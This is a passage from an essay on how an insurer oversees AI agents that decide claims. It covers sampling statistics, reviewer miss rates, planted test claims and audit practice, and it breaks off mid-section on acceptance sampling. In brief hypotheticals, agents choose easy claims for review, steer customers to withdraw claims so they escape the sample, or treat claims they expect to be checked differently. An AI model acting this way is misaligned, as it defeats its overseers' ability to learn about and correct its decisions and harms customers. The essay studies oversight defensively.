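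Suppose reopening a claim costs the insurer $60 in staff time and correspondence. Its reviewers find one overpayment of $25 and another of $900. Management would have rejected both, so both are bad decisions, but it reverses only the larger one. The cost of reversal therefore leaves some bad decisions in place even among the claims that reviewers read. The insurer may also let a wrongful refusal of $900 stand, since the customer bears that loss.

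A decision can therefore stand for several reasons. The principal may know nothing about it, or may know that it is bad but find it too expensive to reverse. Aghion and Tirole add that a principal may deliberately overlook small matters so that her subordinates keep using their initiative, and they distinguish this from rubber-stamping. In all of these cases, the records show the same low number of reversals.

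### Two insurers with the same coverage

Alder and Birch are two invented insurers. Each has AI agents that decide a million claims a month and reviewers who read a random 6,000 of those decisions. At each insurer, 20,000 of the claims come with a blurred receipt, and the agents refuse them. About 120 of these refusals are in the monthly sample.

In March, the management of each insurer changes its standard to accept a blurred receipt if a bank statement confirms the purchase, as it does in all of these claims. Alder's reviewers apply the new standard, and Alder also writes it into the agents' instructions. In April, its agents pay all 20,000 claims. Birch's reviewers apply the same standard and reverse the refusals in the 120 files they read, but nobody changes the agents' instructions. The other 19,880 claims stay refused, and the same thing happens in May.

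Both insurers have coverage of 0.6%, and the management of each may overrule any claim. But only Alder's management controls the unread claims with blurred receipts. Coverage is therefore not enough to determine whether an overseer has real authority over the decisions nobody reads.

Aghion and Tirole's model can't distinguish the two insurers either, because it measures the principal's control by E, how often she is informed about a project, and E is the same for both. Aghion and Tirole assume that nobody can describe the projects in advance, so the principal has to judge each one separately. Alder's management, however, can describe blurred receipts in advance and cover them all with one instruction. Aghion and Tirole's definition of real authority as effective control over decisions still works, but an overseer can have that control without being informed about each case.

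Counting reversals would wrongly make Birch's reviewers seem more powerful than Alder's, because in April Birch's reverse 120 refusals of this kind and Alder's reverse none. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, but only after correcting for subordinates who hold back proposals they expect to be overruled.

Philosophers have a similar idea of control. Prompted by the debate over autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for it. The first is tracking, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) defines as being "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently when the reason was different. Alder's agents track management's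 standard for receipts in this sense, but Birch's don't. The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and can bear moral responsibility for what it does.

### An agent that happens to match

Suppose that Birch's management had never changed its mind and agreed with its agents' decisions on all million claims. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α would be 1. The formula for E then gives zero for any principal with more than one subordinate, so management wouldn't look at any of them.

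Matching decisions of this kind don't amount to control. If a heating system is stuck at 20°C and its dial is disconnected, an owner who likes 20°C may not notice until she wants a different temperature. Birch's management would likewise discover whether it had control only when it wanted a different decision. Until then, control and mere agreement look the same from outside, so an overseer can't establish that it has control just by agreeing with the decisions in a sample.

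Control matters to an insurer even when the agents' decisions are good, because what the insurer wants changes with the law, its prices and its experience of fraud. If nobody keeps the agents' decisions in line with those changes, they will probably stop matching what the insurer wants. Control may not matter to a customer whose claim the agents settle correctly.

A better reply is that such matches are rarely accidental. If Birch had tested ten AI systems, picked the one closest to its own judgment and been prepared to replace it, management would have caused the agreement. Management would then have control, but that control would be slow and blunt because it would have to replace the system to change how the agents treat receipts.

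Another worry, raised by the philosopher Veluwenkamp, is that the reasons an agent responds to may belong to nobody in particular. An agent that refuses to lie to customers because lying is wrong would do so for any insurer, so its honesty doesn't show that this insurer controls it. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons are the ones a principal has because of her role, such as a supervisor's commitment to her own students. For an insurer, these would include the standards its management adopts for its own policies.

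In a passage quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that even an "intelligent and reason-responsive" system isn't under meaningful human control unless its actions trace back to some person's understanding and endorsement. Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that a system under such control could still adopt harmful orientations. Alder's agents would follow an unfair standard as readily as a fair one.

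### Four tests of authority over unreviewed decisions

These cases suggest four questions, which serve from here on as a working criterion of authority over decisions that nobody reviews:

1. Does the overseer learn how good the unreviewed decisions are?
2. Does the overseer influence how the agents make them?
3. Does the overseer have the power to correct them?
4. Does the overseer control which cases people see?

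An overseer can pass a test for some kinds of decision and fail it for others. Answerability is not one of the tests, because people can be answerable for things they don't control. Ministers answer for decisions their officials made without them seeing, and Baum and colleagues argue that a principal must account even for harm she could not have foreseen.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a rival criterion, under which a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power covers much of what the tests of influence and correction check, and epistemic access much of what the test of learning checks. However, the criterion applies to a person, while the four tests apply to a whole arrangement, including how cases reach the reviewers.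 The requirement of fitting intentions is useful because an overseer with every power may not care to use it. Such an overseer would fail the first two tests, which measure what the overseer actually learns and influences.

**Learning.** Keeping records isn't enough to pass this test. Baum and colleagues observe that a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read don't make a system open to inspection, even if every one is correct. Alder and Birch both learn something about their unread claims from their random samples, though their reviewers' miss rates limit how much.

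However, decisions that are acceptable individually can be bad as a group. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. It has a good reason each time, but over a week it turns away mostly students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. A reviewer who checked the refusals individually would approve all of them. An insurer's agents could similarly refuse claims for defensible reasons that mostly affect customers who write poor English. Reviewers can find such a pattern in a sample only if they compare claims with each other and somebody thinks of the right comparison. An overseer who knows that 99% of individual decisions are good may still know little about how the agents treat people overall.

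Alder passes the influence test for blurred receipts, and Birch fails it. Revisions also have to reach the agents in time. Baum and colleagues note that if they arrive too slowly, the next decisions people inspect will have been made before the revision, so people can't tell from them whether it worked.

The main difficulty is that an insurer usually shares its influence with the company that trained the model. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how far a business can move a model's recommendations. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fitted the values developers train into their models, such as safety and honesty, and another that served legitimate business aims. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and can either keep producing or stop to look for the source. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times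 neutrally and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as imminent bankruptcy. He then counted how often pressure reversed a model's majority choice in the dilemmas where the model had initially favoured the developer's values.

| Model | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama, before the developer's alignment training | 66.7% (20 of 30) |
| Llama, after it | 8.8% (5 of 57) |
| GPT | 25.0% (15 of 60) |
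| Claude | 1.7% (1 of 60) |

Park's experiment doesn't establish his conclusion that organisations face a problem "that better prompting cannot resolve". He deliberately kept the prompts simple and described a pressure instead of giving an instruction, so the results don't show that a model wouldn't follow a written rule like Alder's. The untrained Llama's choices were also easy to change because it barely had a preference. In the dilemmas that counted, it had chosen the favoured option only 58% of the time on average. The GPT and Claude models were small (GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

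Park's results show that an overseer can't assume that decisions will change when its priorities do. Authority over people has limits too. Aghion and Tirole quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1951 that a worker generally accepts a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance". A claims handler who refuses to forge a document remains under the insurer's authority in other matters. An AI model's limits are a bigger problem for the insurer, because the model's developer sets them and may change them without asking the insurer. Still, an overseer can have authority within such limits, provided it finds out where they are.

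Once Birch's management notices its mistake, it can order the agents to pay the customers they refused. How much it can repair depends on whether the bad decisions have a common feature. Software could probably find the files with blurred receipts, and the agents could decide them again under the new standard. All ten reviewers would need more than three months to reread 20,000 files at 12 minutes each. If the bad decisions had no common feature, somebody would have to read all one million files to find them.

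An overseer with full legal power may still be unable to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that intervening takes permission, skill and willingness, and that effort, delay and damage to the organisation's reputation all affect whether it is feasible. Some decisions also cannot be undone. If an agent wrongly refuses to pay for a broken boiler in December, a payment in March doesn't undo the months the family spent without heating. I know of no way to defend the test against this objection.

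For decisions like this one, the overseer has to exercise its authority beforehand, by requiring a person's approval or by not letting the agents refuse such claims.

**Selection.** In Aghion and Tirole's model, the person with the information has real authority, so an agent that decides what its overseer sees can gain authority without breaking any rule. Suppose Birch's agents picked the 6,000 claims for review and chose easy ones. Management would read as many files as before but find almost nothing wrong, so it would fail the test of learning and have no reason to use its influence or its power to correct.

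Yet the overseer often knows the least about where the bad decisions are. A customer knows that an agent misread her receipt, and an agent may have a record of how uncertain it was. A good classifier also finds far more bad decisions than a random draw does. An overseer who insisted on choosing every case would lose this information. The test therefore has to let others select some cases, but it requires that they can't hide any from the overseer. The insurer could meet this requirement by accepting flagged claims from any source while reserving part of its reviewers' time for claims that it draws at random from the full million.

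## What a random sample shows about unreviewed decisions

If the insurer's ten reviewers spend a month checking a random sample of 6,000 claims and find no bad decisions, the other 994,000 could still contain some. The reviewers can't tell from the sample which claims those are, but they can estimate a likely upper limit on the number of bad decisions.

### The limit after a clean sample

If a share p of all claims is bad, a randomly chosen claim is good with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all good with probability (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 bad decisions in the million, a sample of 6,000 would come out clean only about once in 400 tries. With 100 bad decisions, it would come out clean more than half the time. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p for which a clean sample has a 5% chance, which gives

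p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 6,000 claims this is 0.0499%, or about 499 bad decisions a month.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for larger samples the limit is close to 3 ÷ n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and for the insurer it gives 500. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 such operations and no deaths can't rule out a death rate of 3%. Researchers who test AI systems use the same calculation. *CORE-RL* (2026), for example, works out that about 45 test runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a system fails in fewer than 1 run in 20.

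The 95% confidence means that if more than 499 of the insurer's decisions were bad, fewer than 1 in 20 samples of this size would contain no bad decisions. That doesn't make 499 a good estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use the upper limit as a cautious estimate may make worse decisions later. If the insurer set aside $800 for each of 499 bad decisions, it would reserve about $400,000 a month for a loss that might be a tenth of that.

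The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the error rate and updating it with the sample. When the sample contains no bad decisions, the estimate depends heavily on the starting point. A manager who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would then expect about 167 bad decisions a month, while another standard starting point, also meant to be neutral, gives 83. An insurer with records of earlier agents' performance would do better to start from those.

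If the reviewers find 60 bad decisions, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75% to 1.25%, or 7,500 to 12,500 bad decisions in the month.

### Why the share sampled hardly matters

Coverage of 0.6% sounds too low to support any conclusion about the rest. But the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many claims it contains. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of an estimate for each group of decisions they sample, which for a single group is

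variance = (1 − n/N) × S² ÷ n

Here n is the number of decisions sampled, N is the total number, and S² measures how much the decisions vary in quality. The share sampled, n/N, appears only in the first factor, which is 0.994 for the insurer. The table shows what happens when reviewers read 6,000 claims and find that 1% are bad.

| Claims decided | Share read | 95% margin around the estimate of 1% |
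|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 50% | ±0.18 percentage points |
| 60,000 | 10% | ±0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | ±0.25 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.006% | ±0.25 |

An insurer that grew a hundredfold could measure its error rate just as precisely with the same ten reviewers, but the same rate would affect more customers. If the reviewers found no errors in a random sample of 6,000 out of 100 million claims, the full set could still include almost 50,000 bad decisions.

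The share of decisions read does matter when it is large. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report that they had no burglary with one where only 10% have reported, again with no burglaries. The first city gives much better grounds for thinking burglary is rare. If the insurer's reviewers read 6,000 of only 12,000 claims and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put the limit at 6 bad decisions. The true limit is 4, because 5 bad decisions would all fall in the unread half only about 3% of the time.

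### Rare and grave errors

An insurer might tolerate 499 bad decisions a month if each were a $25 overpayment. Suppose instead that 5 of the million decisions are disastrous, such as refusing to pay for an emergency operation. Each has a 0.6% chance of being in the sample, so the probability that reviewers see at least one is

1 − 0.994^5 ≈ 3%

To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the insurer would need to review 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, of claims. That is about 450,000 claims a month, which would take 750 reviewers.

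The chance that reviewers have read a disastrous decision grows slowly. After a year there would have been 60 such decisions, and the chance that reviewers had read at least one would be 30%. That chance would take more than eight years to reach 95%, by which time there would have been about 500 disastrous decisions.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean result should change someone's mind. To apply the method to the insurer, suppose the rate of disastrous decisions is either 10 per million or 5 per million. A clean sample of 6,000 is 97% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so a manager who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 49%. A single disastrous decision in the sample should instead raise it to 66%. Kaur examined eight sets of AI safety tests and found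 them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Kaur's remedy is tests that provoke failures. In an illustrative calculation, an unsafe system fails such a test nine times in ten and a safe one fails once in ten. Passing this test once is as informative as passing about 4,400 ordinary tests of a harm that occurs once in a thousand. The insurer could invent 50 emergency claims and run them through its agents. This would help only with disasters somebody had thought of, and only if the agents treated the invented claims like real ones.

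A sample gives indirect evidence about kinds of failure nobody has thought of. A method the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how often new kinds will appear from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 12 of the insurer's 60 bad decisions are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next claim contains a bad decision of a new kind is about 12 in 6,000, or 0.2%. That would be roughly 2,000 claims in the next million.

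*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for a developer who keeps checking the results and stops testing once they look good enough. Stopping at a favourable moment would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit, so the paper derives one that holds whenever the developer stops. The basic method assumes that each test is drawn independently from an unchanging set of tasks. It gives a limit on how often new kinds of failure appear, but not on how bad they are.

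The rule of three can also mislead when it is applied to a kind of error because that kind is missing from the sample. Suppose the insurer's 10,000 bad decisions come in 20 kinds, with 500 of each. Each kind has about a 5% chance of not appearing among the 6,000 sampled claims, so on average one of the 20 will be missing. A manager who applied the rule to that kind would wrongly conclude that it was rarer than the others. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits that allow for many possible failures at once.

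### Sampling some claims more heavily

An insurer that knows where serious errors are likely can sample those claims more heavily. **Stratified sampling** means dividing the decisions into groups and drawing a random sample from each. Suppose the insurer has 900,000 claims under $1,000, 90,000 between $1,000 and $10,000, and 10,000 above that. A simple random sample of 6,000 would contain about 60 of the largest claims. The table compares that sample with a sample of 2,000 from each group, assuming that reviewers find nothing wrong.

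| Size of claim | Reviews in a simple random sample | Upper limit on bad decisions | Reviews in a stratified sample | Upper limit on bad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 5,400 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,350 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 540 | 500 | 2,000 | 130 |
| Over $10,000 | 60 | 490 | 2,000 | 13 |

The insurer learns far more about large claims and less about small ones. Its overall estimate also becomes less precise. If 1% of decisions in every group were bad, the margin of error would widen from ±0.25 to ±0.39 percentage points. The gain can be worth the loss of precision. If management knew that all five disastrous decisions were among the 10,000 largest claims, reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading about 4,500 of those claims.

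Choi and colleagues tested different ways of dividing up the reviews. They grouped exam answers from GPT-5.5, a language model, by the model's stated confidence, then estimated its accuracy from 200 checked answers. The estimate's typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group, but 2.46 when they checked each group in proportion to its size. Stated confidence was often far too high across the models they studied, but this doesn't bias the estimate because they used confidence only to form the groups and drew answers at random within each one. An insurer could likewise group claims using a mediocre fraud score.

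The insurer could also make a claim's chance of selection proportional to the money at stake. Auditors call this dollar-unit sampling, because they in effect pick individual dollars at random and examine the items that contain them. If customers claim $600 million a month and the insurer picks 6,000 of those dollars, it picks one in every 100,000. A $15,000 claim then has a 15% chance of selection, and a $300 claim has 0.3%. If the five disastrous refusals each involved a $15,000 operation, the chance of seeing at least one would rise from 3% to 56%. A clean sample would also show, with 95% confidence, that bad decisions affected less than about $300,000 of the money claimed.

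This method provides less information about decisions where the harm is large but the sum is small. The refusal of a $300 boiler repair in December is half as likely to be in this sample as in a simple random one. The insurer also has to weight claims by the amount the customer asked for, because weighting by the amount paid would leave claims that the agents refused outright with no chance of selection.

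Estimates of the total money lost can also look more certain than they are. The *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* summarises studies of stratified samples in which, when errors were rare, the confidence intervals for several estimates contained the true value less often than stated. Most items in such a sample contain no error, so a sample that misses the few large errors gives a low estimate with too narrow a margin of error.

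### From the sample to the rest

Management might reason from its sample to the unread claims like this:

1. The 6,000 claims are a random sample of the agents' decisions.
2. The reviewers judged each one correctly.
3. The agents still decide claims as they did when the reviewers took the sample.
4. A reviewer can tell whether a decision is bad by examining it alone.
5. Therefore the unread decisions, including next month's, are bad about as often as those in the sample.

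The conclusion follows if the four premises are true, but each can fail.

Without random selection, the reviewed claims establish almost nothing about the others. Choi and colleagues calculate what checked cases prove by themselves. Applied to the insurer, their method shows that between 6,000 and 1,000,000 of its decisions are good. A large sample doesn't make up for a poor method of selection. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, received more than two million replies to an election poll but predicted the wrong winner, because its mailing lists did not represent the voters.

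Even when the insurer's computer draws claims at random, it can leave some out. If an agent persuades a customer to withdraw a claim, the case may never enter the list of decided claims. Reviewers may also replace a file they can't open with an easier one, and the files they skip are probably worse than average. Management can prevent both problems by drawing from every contact with a customer and counting each unreadable file as a possible bad decision. Agents that can tell which claims people will check, and that handle those claims differently, are harder to deal with.

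**Correct judgment.** If reviewers miss some bad decisions, a sample can look clean when it isn't. The upper limit then becomes

limit with misses = limit without misses ÷ (1 − miss rate)

| Miss rate | Upper limit on bad decisions after a clean sample |
|---|---|
| 0% | 499 |
| 30% | 713 |
| 61% | 1,280 |
| 95% | 9,983 |

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the 30% miss rate, which is for rare targets in the baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. The higher figures are the miss rate for silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* and the worst miss rate reported for baggage screeners. If reviewers miss 95% of bad decisions, a sample that appears clean is consistent with almost 1% of decisions being bad, the rate in the worked case.

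These calculations treat every bad decision as equally easy to miss. If reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of forged receipt, they will miss every one, however large the sample is. For the same reason, when researchers report no side effects in a drug trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly they looked for them.

Reviewers also reject some good decisions. Suppose they miss 30% of bad decisions and wrongly reject 1% of good ones. If 1% of decisions are bad, they will reject about 101 of the 6,000 claims, and more than half of those rejections will be mistaken. A second reviewer can find these mistakes by rereading the 101 files, but would have to reread the other 5,899 to find the bad decisions that were missed.

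### Planting known bad claims

An insurer can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting claims that it already knows the agents decided badly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in airports, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot the weapon are told immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training.

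If the insurer planted 100 bad claims and its reviewers missed 30, the miss rate would probably be between about 21% and 39%. The upper limit after an otherwise clean sample would then be between about 630 and 820. Reading the planted claims would take 1,200 of the reviewers' 72,000 minutes, which is little time for such a useful correction.

Planted cases can also make people better at searching. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 extra displays with feedback, whether the extra displays were grouped together or spread through the task. False alarms remained rare. But when students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it.

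This suggests that planting inflated invoices would help reviewers find inflated invoices but do little to help them find wrongful refusals. The miss rate for the planted invoices would then understate how often reviewers miss wrongful refusals. The insurer should plant many kinds of bad decision, though it can't plant a kind it hasn't recognised.

Other evidence on detection is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) discusses several experiments in which feedback on every trial made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that there was usually nothing to find. An insurer can still plant claims to measure how often its reviewers miss them,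 even if the reviewers don't improve.

### When the agents change or fail in bursts

A random sample spread over a whole month gives a valid average for that month even if the agents change partway through, but that average may not describe the current agents. Suppose the developer updates the model after day 20 of a 30-day month, and the share of bad decisions rises from 0.5% to 2%. Reviewers reading 200 claims a day would find about 20 bad decisions before the update and 40 after it. The monthly report would show 1%, half the current rate.

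Management can see the change by sorting the results by date, and should start a new count whenever it learns of an update. The new count takes time to become useful. If an update introduces a new kind of bad decision that affects 1 claim in 2,000, reviewers will take ten days on average to find the first one, and by then the agents will have made about 170 of them.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that doesn't require the agents to stay the same. Software gives each decision a confidence score. A person reviews every decision that scores below a threshold, plus a small random sample of those above it. When a reviewer finds a bad decision above the threshold in a spot check, the threshold rises and people review more decisions. When a reviewer finds a bad decision below it, the threshold falls slightly.

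Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of bad decisions that escape review ends up near a chosen target, however the agents change and even if the confidence scores are worthless. The gap between the actual share and the target is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ number of bad decisions

where γ is the chance of a spot check and η sets how far the threshold moves each time. If γ is 1 in 200 and η is 0.01, the gap is at most 300 divided by the number of bad decisions. With 10,000 bad decisions, that is 3 percentage points. With only 5, the formula gives 6,000%, which is no guarantee at all.

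The method also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and it doesn't limit their workload. If the confidence scores were no better than random, the insurer would have to review about 80% of its claims to miss only 20% of bad decisions. After a bad update, Gibbs and colleagues' threshold could therefore rise so high that ten reviewers would be far too few.

Short bursts of failures are hard to detect in a random sample. Suppose a database fault makes the agents refuse every claim for ten minutes. That would affect about 230 claims, with a 1 in 4 chance that the sample would include none of them. If it included one or two, they would look like ordinary mistakes unless somebody noticed when the decisions were made.

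Larger bursts are easy to detect once they happen but hard to rule out beforehand. Suppose a misread policy change could lead the agents to decide 100,000 claims badly in one month. After eleven months without such an event, the insurer has 66,000 clean reviews but only eleven clean months. Applying the formula for a clean sample to months instead of claims gives an upper limit of 24% on the chance of a burst next month. Reading more claims in each of those months would not have lowered that limit.

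### Harm spread over many decisions

Some harm isn't visible in any single file. Suppose a customer claims for the same stolen laptop twice, under two policies, and the agents pay both times. Each claim looks valid by itself. The chance that both are in the sample is 0.6% × 0.6%, or about 1 in 28,000. Even with 1,000 such pairs in a month, reviewers would have less than a 4% chance of receiving both claims from at least one pair.

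The insurer could instead pick customers at random and have reviewers read all of each customer's claims. This would reveal the duplicates, but it would usually give a less precise estimate of the overall error rate, because claims from the same customer tend to be similar. Software that searches all million claims for matching items would be better still, if somebody had thought to look for them.

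The unequal treatment of customers who write poor English is another example. Suppose they make up 5% of customers, and the agents refuse 14% of their claims but 10% of everyone else's. A random sample would contain about 300 claims from the smaller group, too few to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. Software can find the difference without a sample by counting refusals in all million records, but people still have to read some of the files to learn whether the agents had good reasons for it.

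### What management can do with an average

An insurer that deals with these problems can learn roughly what share of its agents' individual decisions were bad in a given period. If its human claims handlers used to get 3% of decisions wrong, an estimate between 0.75% and 1.25% would be a strong reason to keep the agents. Management could also use the estimate to reject a model update or to decide how much money to set aside for mistakes.

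But knowing an average meets only part of the test of learning, and learning is only one of the four tests of authority. A customer can't tell from the average whether her own claim was decided correctly, and management can know the average without acting on it. For example, Birch's management can estimate from its sample that 2% of all claims, give or take 0.4 percentage points, have blurred receipts and are wrongly refused, yet its agents keep refusing them.

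## What follows when a sample fails: audit opinions, rejected batches and extrapolated claims

Financial auditors, factories and Medicare (the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people) have rules for what happens after a sample turns out badly, but Birch does not. An auditor may withhold a clean opinion, a factory may inspect the whole batch, and Medicare may demand money back for claims that nobody reread.

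### From checking every entry to testing

Financial auditors used to come much closer to full review. Matthews (2006) traced the techniques of British auditors since Victorian times, using textbooks, trade journals, interviews and questionnaires. Until the 1960s, an auditor typically compared entries with receipts, checked that clerks had copied figures correctly from one book to another, and redid the additions. Auditors often did part of the client's accounting too. They then began relying on samples and on the client's systems for preventing mistakes. Matthews attributes the change to clients becoming larger and more professional.

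Auditors now offer "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. This is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, justifies the remaining uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion would do. If that comparison doesn't justify any uncertainty, the auditor has to examine every item.

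When planning a sample, the auditor sets a tolerable misstatement, the most error an account could contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong. The auditor then projects the errors found in the sample onto the whole account. In one PCAOB example, an auditor checks every twentieth item and finds overstatements of $3,000, which project to $60,000. In another, the tolerable misstatement for a $1 million account is $50,000 and the projected error is $10,000, so the auditor can be reasonably sure that the true error doesn't exceed $50,000. If the projected error were close to $50,000, the auditor couldn't rule out a true error above that limit.

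The insurer in the worked case could do the same. If its reviewers found $9,000 of overpayments in their 0.6% sample, management would project $1.5 million for the month. Management should set a limit for overpayments before it sees the result, because afterwards it can always decide that the result was tolerable.

The PCAOB distinguishes two risks in audit sampling. **Sampling risk** is the risk that the sample differs from the whole. **Nonsampling risk** covers everything else, such as failing to recognise a misstatement in a document or choosing a test that can't reveal it. For example, an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's records won't discover debts that the company never recorded. A reviewer's miss rate is part of nonsampling risk, and it remains even if reviewers read every claim.

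According to the PCAOB, auditors can make nonsampling risk negligible through good planning, supervision and conduct of the firm's practice. The miss rates in *Looks Fine to Me* and the visual search experiments suggest this is optimistic for people looking for rare errors. An amendment to the paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026, alongside a new quality control standard for audit firms. In August 2025, the PCAOB (2025) postponed both by a year because some firms could not have been ready in time.

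### Relying on the client's controls

Companies have internal controls, procedures that prevent errors or catch them, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. An auditor who has reason to trust those controls can test fewer transactions. The PCAOB expresses the relationship as

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × risk that other checks miss it × risk that the sample misses it

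Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% risk of missing a material misstatement and assumes that one would occur without controls (an inherent risk of 100%). If the controls would fail to stop it half the time and other checks would miss it 30% of the time, the auditor can accept a 33% chance that the sample misses it, because 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 5%. If the auditor could not rely on controls or other checks, that chance could be no higher than 5%.

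In 2023, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, compared the methods of seven large firms for its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. It entered the same case into each firm's calculator: £31.5 million of transactions, a limit of £1.2 million on misstatement, high risk and no evidence from other work. The calculators gave sample sizes between 71 and 79. The rule of three gives almost the same answer, since 3 × 31.5 ÷ 1.2 is about 79. If the auditor could let the risk of the sample missing a misstatement above the limit rise to 33%, the same reasoning would require only about 29 items.

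An auditor who relies on controls and other checks can therefore skip more than half of the testing. If the controls actually stop nothing, the true risk in the example is 10% instead of 5%, and if the other checks are worthless too, it is 33%. The FRC found that some audit teams had claimed more evidence from other work than that work provided, usually without explaining why, and had then tested too few items.

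Auditors are supposed to test controls before relying on them. In a PCAOB example, an auditor checks 60 occasions on which a control should have operated and finds no failures, which is enough to treat the failure rate as below 5%. With two failures, the auditor could not have drawn that conclusion.

Auditors also accept much less certainty when they consider an account low-risk. The firms in the FRC's review generally required 90% to 95% confidence for the most serious risks but only 33% to 50% for low ones. In a simplified example from the FRC, an auditor reaches 90% by adding 60% from controls to 30% from a sample. Adding the figures overstates the combined confidence. If the two kinds of evidence fail independently, both would miss a misstatement 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7), so the combined confidence would be only 72%.

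An insurer could make the same mistake with AI agents. If management halves the random sample because software already blocks refusals that cite no policy clause, it is relying on that software as a control and should test how often bad refusals get through.

### The limits of an opinion

If an auditor finds a material misstatement, the company's directors decide whether to correct the accounts. If they refuse, the auditor can state in the published opinion that the accounts are wrong. Companies usually want to avoid that, which gives the auditor some influence. But the auditor can't instruct staff or reverse a payment, and the company pays the auditor's fee.

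Auditing is therefore good evidence that a small sample can support a conclusion about a million transactions, but weaker evidence that the person who draws the sample has authority over those transactions. The insurer's management is better placed than an auditor because it can rewrite the agents' instructions, but it gives up that advantage if it only reads the monthly estimate.

In 1994 the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing had spread from finance into hospitals, universities and much else, and that submitting to an audit made an organisation look legitimate whatever the audit actually involved. He described audit as a process in which "newly perceived difficulties and dangers can be ritually purified". Auditors increasingly examined an organisation's system for checking itself instead of its work. The public expected more assurance than audits provided, and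 in Power's view this suited both auditors, who could charge high fees, and regulators, who could appear to be in control.

Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, objects that Power never defines audit, which lets him treat very different activities as one. She also argues that he leaves out the people who would benefit from better audits. Charities and trade unions regularly demand environmental and social audits, and companies regularly resist them, which would be odd if the results were meaningless. In 1997, an audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young revealed lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam that made shoes for Nike. Maltby also cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after it failed to detect fraud at the energy company Enron, against Power's claim that the success or failure of an audit is never a public fact.

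Maltby's examples show that some audits find real faults and that some failures become public, but not how common either is. The FRC's findings fit both accounts, because audit teams recorded assurance their work didn't justify, as Power might have predicted, and a regulator discovered this in their papers. The dispute is easier to settle for a particular insurer, because somebody can list what management changed after each of the last twelve monthly reports on the agents. If the reports described faults and management changed nothing, the reviews were a ritual in Power's sense, however carefully the reviewers read.

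### Rejecting a whole batch

Factories use samples to decide what to do with a batch of goods. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed a method called acceptance sampling. An inspector draws n items at random from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c of them, the acceptance number, are defective. If the batch fails, staff inspect every item and replace the defective ones.

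If a share p of a large batch is defective and c is 1, the chance that the batch passes is

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The first term is the chance of finding no defective items, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. The table gives the results for batches of 10,000 items, with a sample of 60 from each.

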